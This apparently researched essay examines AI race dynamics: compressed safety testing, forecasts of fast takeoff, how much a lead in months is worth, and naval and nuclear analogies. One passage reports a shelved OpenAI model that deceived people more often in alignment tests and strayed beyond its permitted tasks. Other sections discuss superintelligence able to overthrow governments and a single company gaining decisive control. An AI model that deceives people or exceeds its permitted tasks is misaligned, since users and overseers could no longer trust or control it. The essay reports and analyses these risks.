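Safety testing got shorter once rivals caught up. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed GPT-4o's safety tests into about a week to meet a launch date in May, one day before Google's annual conference. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its staff. In *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), the Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to examine o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, which is probably part of the explanation.

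Neither case closely followed a sudden jump. Before GPT-4o, the main change was that Claude 3 Opus had caught up with GPT-4, an advance of 0.3 points on the Epoch index. The short tests of o3 came three months after R1, but OpenAI had already released o1-preview, o1 and o3-mini within five months, so it was moving quickly before DeepSeek added pressure. The evidence links shorter testing to close competition, as Armstrong and colleagues' model would predict.

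Written safety policies explicitly link a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, say publicly that it was making the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Similarly, under Anthropic's October 2024 *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own because its contribution to the total risk would be small.

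Anthropic wrote its clause before R1 was released, so the clause can't have been a reaction to R1. OpenAI's came three months after R1, and nothing in its wording refers to DeepSeek. These clauses allow companies to relax their safeguards, but they don't show that any company has. But if a careless follower suddenly reached the frontier, it would meet the conditions in every careful company's clause at once, and each company could reason that relaxing its own safeguards added little risk.

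### Delays and pledges

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do.

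The news came two days before Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's best public model, so the decision preceded Google's advance. But OpenAI still held back after Google took first place in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra only in mid-November. It let a rival lead a close race for several weeks, which counts against the simplest version of the corner-cutting claim. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait, because customers don't want a model that deceives them and would bear much of the harm. A danger that fell mainly on people other than customers would be a harder test of whether a company will delay a release for safety.

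Anthropic went further on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

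The announcement came three weeks after Fable 5.2 and one week after the proofs of VP ≠ VNP. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, so there is no good evidence that either event did. Rapid progress in general is a more plausible reason, which would make this a case of fast advances leading to more caution.

The delay sets Anthropic back by much less than six weeks. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay's nominal length. Smaller experiments continue, and they produce many of the ideas that a later training run will use. Other companies have not stopped either. Anthropic also has an unreleased model that is stronger than any it sells. The pledge therefore shows that a leading company will accept a small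 setback in a close race, but not that it would give up its position.

How much of their lead American companies would lose in a longer pause depends partly on how Chinese companies keep up. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from domestic compute, talent and data, and a part from the United States. The second includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the output of a better one. If distillation explains much of the recent catching up, Chinese progress would slow when American progress did, and a pause would shrink the lead less than the current gap of several months suggests. If most of the capability is homegrown, a six-month pause could erase nearly the whole lead.

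## Forecasts of sudden AI progress compared with the historical cases

In 2011 the trading firm Jane Street hosted a debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson on whether AI would cause an intelligence explosion (Patel, 2026, *Noam Brown*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast). Yudkowsky expected a sudden takeoff, in which an AI that could improve its own design might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or less. He pointed out that human brains are built much like chimpanzee brains but give humans vastly more power, so a small change in design can have an enormous effect.

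Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that takeoff would be continuous. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and that system will already have sped up research. By his definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than any growth on record. AI Impacts also doubted that there would be a jump around human-level AI, after its researchers reviewed the usual arguments for one in 2018 and found none convincing.

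A continuous takeoff can start soon and still be fast. In November 2026, Christiano estimated a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

### A jump or a faster trend

In a faster trend, progress continues at a higher rate, and no single advance has to stand out as it does in a jump. A jump and a faster trend can occur together. The record temperature for superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, rose slowly from 4 kelvin in 1911 to about 30 in 1986. A material discovered the next year raised it above 90, and related materials raised it to about 125 by 1988. Grace sees this as a case of a discovery bringing a new rate of progress more than a single jump.

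The most striking recent evidence of faster AI progress comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), in which OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about what comes next. A perplexity of four means the model's average uncertainty is equivalent to a choice between four equally likely options. The pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both are better.

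In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures on behalf of METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. If loss is measured in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year until February 2026 and at a rate of about 14% a year afterwards.

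AI Impacts' formula can convert this change into years of progress at the old rate. Nine months at the new rate lowers loss by 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate, so by November OpenAI was about four and a half years ahead of its earlier trend. That is less than the ten years AI Impacts required for a jump, and the gain came from several models, so it looks more like a faster trend.

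The speed-up may be so large partly because it followed unusually slow progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI spent two of those years failing to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied all its accumulated research at once. If so, part of the sevenfold increase comes from catching up and will not last. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits the test used only a small amount of text.

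Loss also doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A rival watching only OpenAI's loss would have missed this 22-point advance. A rival could also make the opposite mistake and read a record score as a sudden jump. In November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied for the record on the Epoch index, but that record was only about five months ahead of the index's trend.

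Other measures also show faster progress. METR estimates the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that AI can complete with a success rate of about 50%. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this length used to double every seven months but has lately doubled every three and a half, or grown about tenfold a year. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not been training their models for.

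A lead can reset without a sudden jump if one company's models start improving faster. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that continued into late 2026, OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. OpenAI overtook its rivals after the first change, and Anthropic caught up after the second. If one company gains 14 index points a year and another gains 6, the gap shifts by 8 points in a year, more than most recent leads.

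Even with good data, it can be hard to tell a jump from a faster trend. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's graph of Anthropic's models and finds that it fits a jump with Mythos, the company's largest type of model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. METR's assessment is evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by faster progress. Rivals have even less evidence to judge by, because Anthropic did not let METR share most of the underlying data.

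### What forecasters now expect

The AI Futures Project bases its forecasts on a model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model tracks effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gains from better methods, and estimates how much of it AI would need to replace human programmers. One way to estimate this is from how much faster programmers work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals. If programmers now work 1.5 times as fast, for example, three doublings would take them to 2, 3 and then 5 times. As AI takes over more of the work, better methods arrive sooner, and so does the next stage of automation.

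In August 2026 this approach changed the group's forecasts only slightly. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically (plausible range: 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of so large an effect by November below 4%.

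They then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new estimate. In these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. "Superhuman AI researcher" means AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
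| AI Futures Project | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |

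The first three forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development. The figures for Kokotajlo and Erdil come from Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Still, he and Kokotajlo agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% isn't huge, and that either figure is high enough to need a plan.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. He had watched AI advance in fields where a computer can check the answer, and he thinks much AI research is similar. Pachocki thinks the same could happen in his own field, with a burst of better training methods as early as 2027.

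These forecasts deserve some caution because they have changed a lot on little evidence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February 2026 that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted a year before. They later raised that figure to 75%. By November, Lifland and colleagues thought the AI-driven part of the acceleration was five months ahead of the same predictions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) warns that when growth feeds on itself, small differences in acceleration lead to very different dates. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

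None of these forecasts requires a jump in the strict sense. Most describe growth that gets steeper as AI does more of the research.

### What a lead in months is worth

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* restates Kokotajlo's 2019 argument that even a gradual takeoff could give one competitor a decisive strategic advantage. He reasoned that for much of history a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer everyone else, but since the Industrial Revolution it probably has been, because each year now brings more progress. If AI sped up progress by another 10 to 100 times, a lead of between about four months and three years might be enough, and leads of that length are fairly common.

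A six-month lead is a gap of 7 points when progress runs at 14 index points a year, and 35 points when progress is five times as fast. If 7 points separate two similar models, 35 might separate a useful assistant from a system that outperforms whole research teams.

Kokotajlo later found that he had wrongly treated a lead in secret ideas as a lead in time in his argument. He compares two competitors that keep all their discoveries secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. If one starts three seconds later, it stays three seconds behind while the distance between them grows. But most discoveries do not stay secret, and shared discoveries are like a strong wind behind both cars. If the wind provided nine-tenths of each car's acceleration, the distance would grow only slightly, and at high speed the second car would cover it in much less than three seconds.

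The table applies this to the index. In the last row, the leader's private discoveries add an invented 2 points to its lead.

| Situation | Lead in points | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Before progress speeds up | 7 | 6 |
| Five times as fast, follower still six months behind | 35 | 6 |
| Five times as fast, same gap in points | 7 | 1.2 |
| Five times as fast, gap slightly larger | 9 | 1.5 |

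The record since 2023 fits the lower rows better. GPT-4 led for 352 days when the best score was rising by about 6 points a year, which amounts to a lead of about 6 points. The median of the six later OpenAI leads was 115 days at 14 points a year, or about 4 points. Leads therefore shrank much more in time than in points, as Kokotajlo's correction would predict if companies learn a lot from each other. However, seven leads are a small sample, and the companies had not yet handed most of their research to AI.

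That could change the result, because a leader can use its best AI for research before anyone else has it. Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7 in November 2026, and considered a figure of 1.2 for May. A company six months behind might therefore still be at 1.2. If both stayed at those speeds for a year, the leader would gain another six months of progress at the historical rate. In practice the follower's AI would improve too, so the follower might remain six months behind while the gap in capability widened.

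Secrecy may also become easier. During the Industrial Revolution, rivals had decades to copy machines and hire away workers. A fast takeoff might give them months, and Kokotajlo thinks spying and leaks may not speed up as much as the research does. He guesses that a company producing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could still gain a decisive advantage. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company would not have to fight its government if it could gain control through lobbying and other political means.

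A lead measured in months also has to last long enough to be useful. A country that needs two years to build new weapons and train people to use them gains little from being five weeks ahead. During those two years, its rival could catch up in AI and begin building its own weapons.

### What counts as AI's fleet

A navy's main asset was its ships, while an AI company's assets include models, chips, unpublished methods and researchers, which lose value at very different rates.

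Models lose their lead fastest. The best public score rose by 19 points between December 2025 and November 2026, so the model that led at the start of that period was well behind the best one by the end. A lead in models therefore means being better able than rivals to produce the next one.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief scientist, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated the number. But he also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

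Both can be true because companies need compute to find better methods as well as to use them. Researchers test many ideas on smaller models before a large training run, and AI that does research needs chips to run on. In this respect, chips are more like shipyards than ships. When a new type of battleship made the old fleet second-rate, Britain built the replacements in the same yards, and AI companies can likewise use their existing chips for new models.

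A competitor with more compute does not stay ahead for long, however, unless it keeps buying chips. Worldwide additions to computing capacity have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chips from a year ago make up only about 40% of today's total, and those from two years ago make up 16%, even if all of them are still in use. American buyers have received about 7.2 times as much compute as Chinese buyers since 2022, so they have led in new deliveries as well as in old stock. If new chips kept arriving in the same proportion, China would not gain much even if every old chip became worthless.

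A better method would not close that gap either if everyone learned it. If it doubled what each chip could do, the ratio would still be 7.2. The gap might even grow, because many methods help more at larger scale (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If the benefit grows smoothly in between, a competitor with 7.2 times the compute gains about a quarter more from the method, and its effective lead rises to about 9 times.

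The chips may also end up with very few companies. The podcast guest in *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026) predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028, because they earn more from it than other buyers do and can outbid them. Resetting such a lead would probably require a new kind of chip that the leaders did not have, or a method that made large amounts of compute unnecessary. In January 2025, investors briefly thought DeepSeek had found such a method.

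AI could also make other countries' military stocks less valuable. *AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times as fast by 2030, so that by 2040 the science has advanced as far as it otherwise would in a century. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and such submarines deter an attack only while they are hard to find. In this scenario, before the last of them first went to sea, detection science would already be fifty years beyond the level planners had expected it to reach by the end of that submarine's service.

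The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, and submarine designers would have AI too. But the example shows how a faster trend in AI could reset leads in another technology and make countries that were not competing in AI more afraid of attack.

### AI beside the ironclad, the Dreadnought, the bomb and the missile

The AI row describes the position in late 2026. The others describe what happened after each jump.

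| Technology | Who made the jump | Value the old stock kept | How fast rivals copied it | Visibility | What limited production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ironclad, 1860 | France, the weaker navy | Little in a fleet battle, more overseas | First British ship in 14 months, lasting lead in six years | High, since France did not hide it | Ironworks, shipyards and money |
| Dreadnought, 1906 | Britain, the leader | Some, since old battleships could fight each other | About three years | Ships visible, future building uncertain | Shipyards, guns and money |
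| Atomic bomb, 1945 | United States | Little for conventional bomber fleets, much for armies and navies | Four years, with help from spies | Use in war public, stocks and Soviet progress secret | Bomb material and assembly |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Soviet Union, behind in bombers | Nearly all, until missiles were numerous | United States ahead in numbers by 1961 | Tests visible, numbers hidden | A cumbersome first design |
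| AI | Several American companies in turn | Almost none for models, much for chips | Usually two to seven months between leading companies | Public models visible, internal ones mostly hidden | Chips, electricity and data centres |

France and the Soviet Union were behind when they moved first, but neither could build enough of the new weapon to keep its advantage. In AI, the next jump is more likely to come from a leader, because the companies with the most compute can run the most experiments. A one-sided jump is therefore more likely than it was in the naval competition of 1858. DeepSeek shows that a follower can still produce cheaper methods, but the leaders could use those methods too.

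AI is also much quicker to copy than any of the weapons. A navy that obtained the Dreadnought's plans still needed about three years to build the ship. A company that learns a better training method can try it on chips it already owns, and a thief who takes the finished model can skip training. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and might steal the model too. The thief would still need compute to run many copies, so theft would narrow a gap in model capability much more than a gap in output.

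New AI models could be produced in quantity much faster than the first atomic bombs were. The United States had only nine bombs a year after Hiroshima. An AI company can run a new model on the chips that trained it, so it might have thousands of copies working within days. If those copies did useful military research, whoever controlled them could achieve more in a few months of monopoly than the United States did in the first few months of its atomic monopoly. Factories would still limit how quickly anyone could turn the results into weapons.

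Visibility, or how well rivals can see each other's progress, is the feature governments and companies could change most easily. In 1909 Britain proposed that naval attachés inspect British and German shipyards, but Germany refused. OpenAI has now published its record of pretraining loss, and Pachocki accepts that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. He wants companies to adopt common limits on loss, and to cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's curve, but he warns that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. Companies could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss doesn't measure, or use the wait to find better training methods and then advance faster.

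The ironclad is probably the best match for ordinary AI progress. Better guns made the French ironclads obsolete within about two years, and Britain gained because it could afford to keep replacing its ships. AI companies have to replace their models several times a year, which favours those with the most compute and money. A secret intelligence explosion would be more like the atomic bomb, because one competitor would have something nobody else had and the others would have to guess how much it could do.

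### The naval race as an argument about AI policy

In *AI Race*, Prasad and Welch use the Dreadnought to argue that the United States must stay ahead of China. Their article appeared in the newsletter ChinaTalk after an open letter in 2023 called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They distinguish definite races, which have a finish line, from indefinite ones, in which a competitor must constantly keep up and can recover from any loss. They give the Anglo-German naval race as an example of an indefinite race and think the AI race is another.

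Prasad and Welch wrongly state that Germany had four dreadnoughts by 1908 and Britain two. Those numbers match the ships in each country's programme for the single budget year 1908–09. Britain had built or was building nine ships of the new type when it planned that programme, compared with Germany's four. Germany did not complete its first until 1909. Prasad and Welch present one year of faster German ordering as a German lead, much as alarmed newspapers did at the time.

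They also write that if Britain built one dreadnought, Germany could build two, but Tirpitz could at best hope for two ships to every three British ones, because British yards were faster and cheaper. A follower can recover from any setback only if it can produce more than the leader. For China, the comparable question is how quickly it can make or buy advanced chips.

The classification is useful, but it depends on what AI turns out to be. If progress continues without a finish line, a country that falls six months behind can catch up later. But a decisive strategic advantage would be a finish line. Prasad and Welch claim that even short-lived differences in AI could have long-term consequences. This is hard to reconcile with a race in which any loss is reversible, unless one of those differences leads to a war.

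They do think that could happen. If China briefly caught up with the United States but did not expect to stay level, its leader, Xi Jinping, might feel that he had to attack Taiwan now or never. They call this feeling "temporal claustrophobia", a term they borrow from the historian Nicholas Mulder, and conclude that the United States should increase its lead.

Mulder's examples support a different conclusion at least as well. Chinese Nationalist leaders were readier to fight in 1937 because they expected Japan to grow stronger every year. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because it expected to become more dependent on American trade. In both cases, the side that felt pressure to act soon expected its position to get worse. A growing American lead in AI could put China in the same position, particularly if a jump made the lead grow quickly. Britain's response to the naval scare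 of 1909 is better evidence for Prasad and Welch. Britain ordered eight ships in a year, Tirpitz privately all but admitted defeat, and Germany did not go to war over it.

According to an editor's note in the article, navies before 1914 competed in battleships and underinvested in submarines, and many were surprised in the Second World War by how much more aircraft carriers mattered than battleships. Governments that compare AI programmes by benchmark scores or numbers of chips may likewise be measuring the wrong thing.

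Pruet and colleagues prefer to compare AI with the first years of the Cold War, when several new technologies arrived together and governments took decades to adapt to them. They also argue that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often mattered more than particular weapons. Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary they interviewed, thinks the military effect of AI will depend mainly on how well the armed forces absorb it. The Dreadnought required less adjustment because sailors already knew how to run a battleship, whereas a navy that received a much better AI model would first have to decide how to use it.
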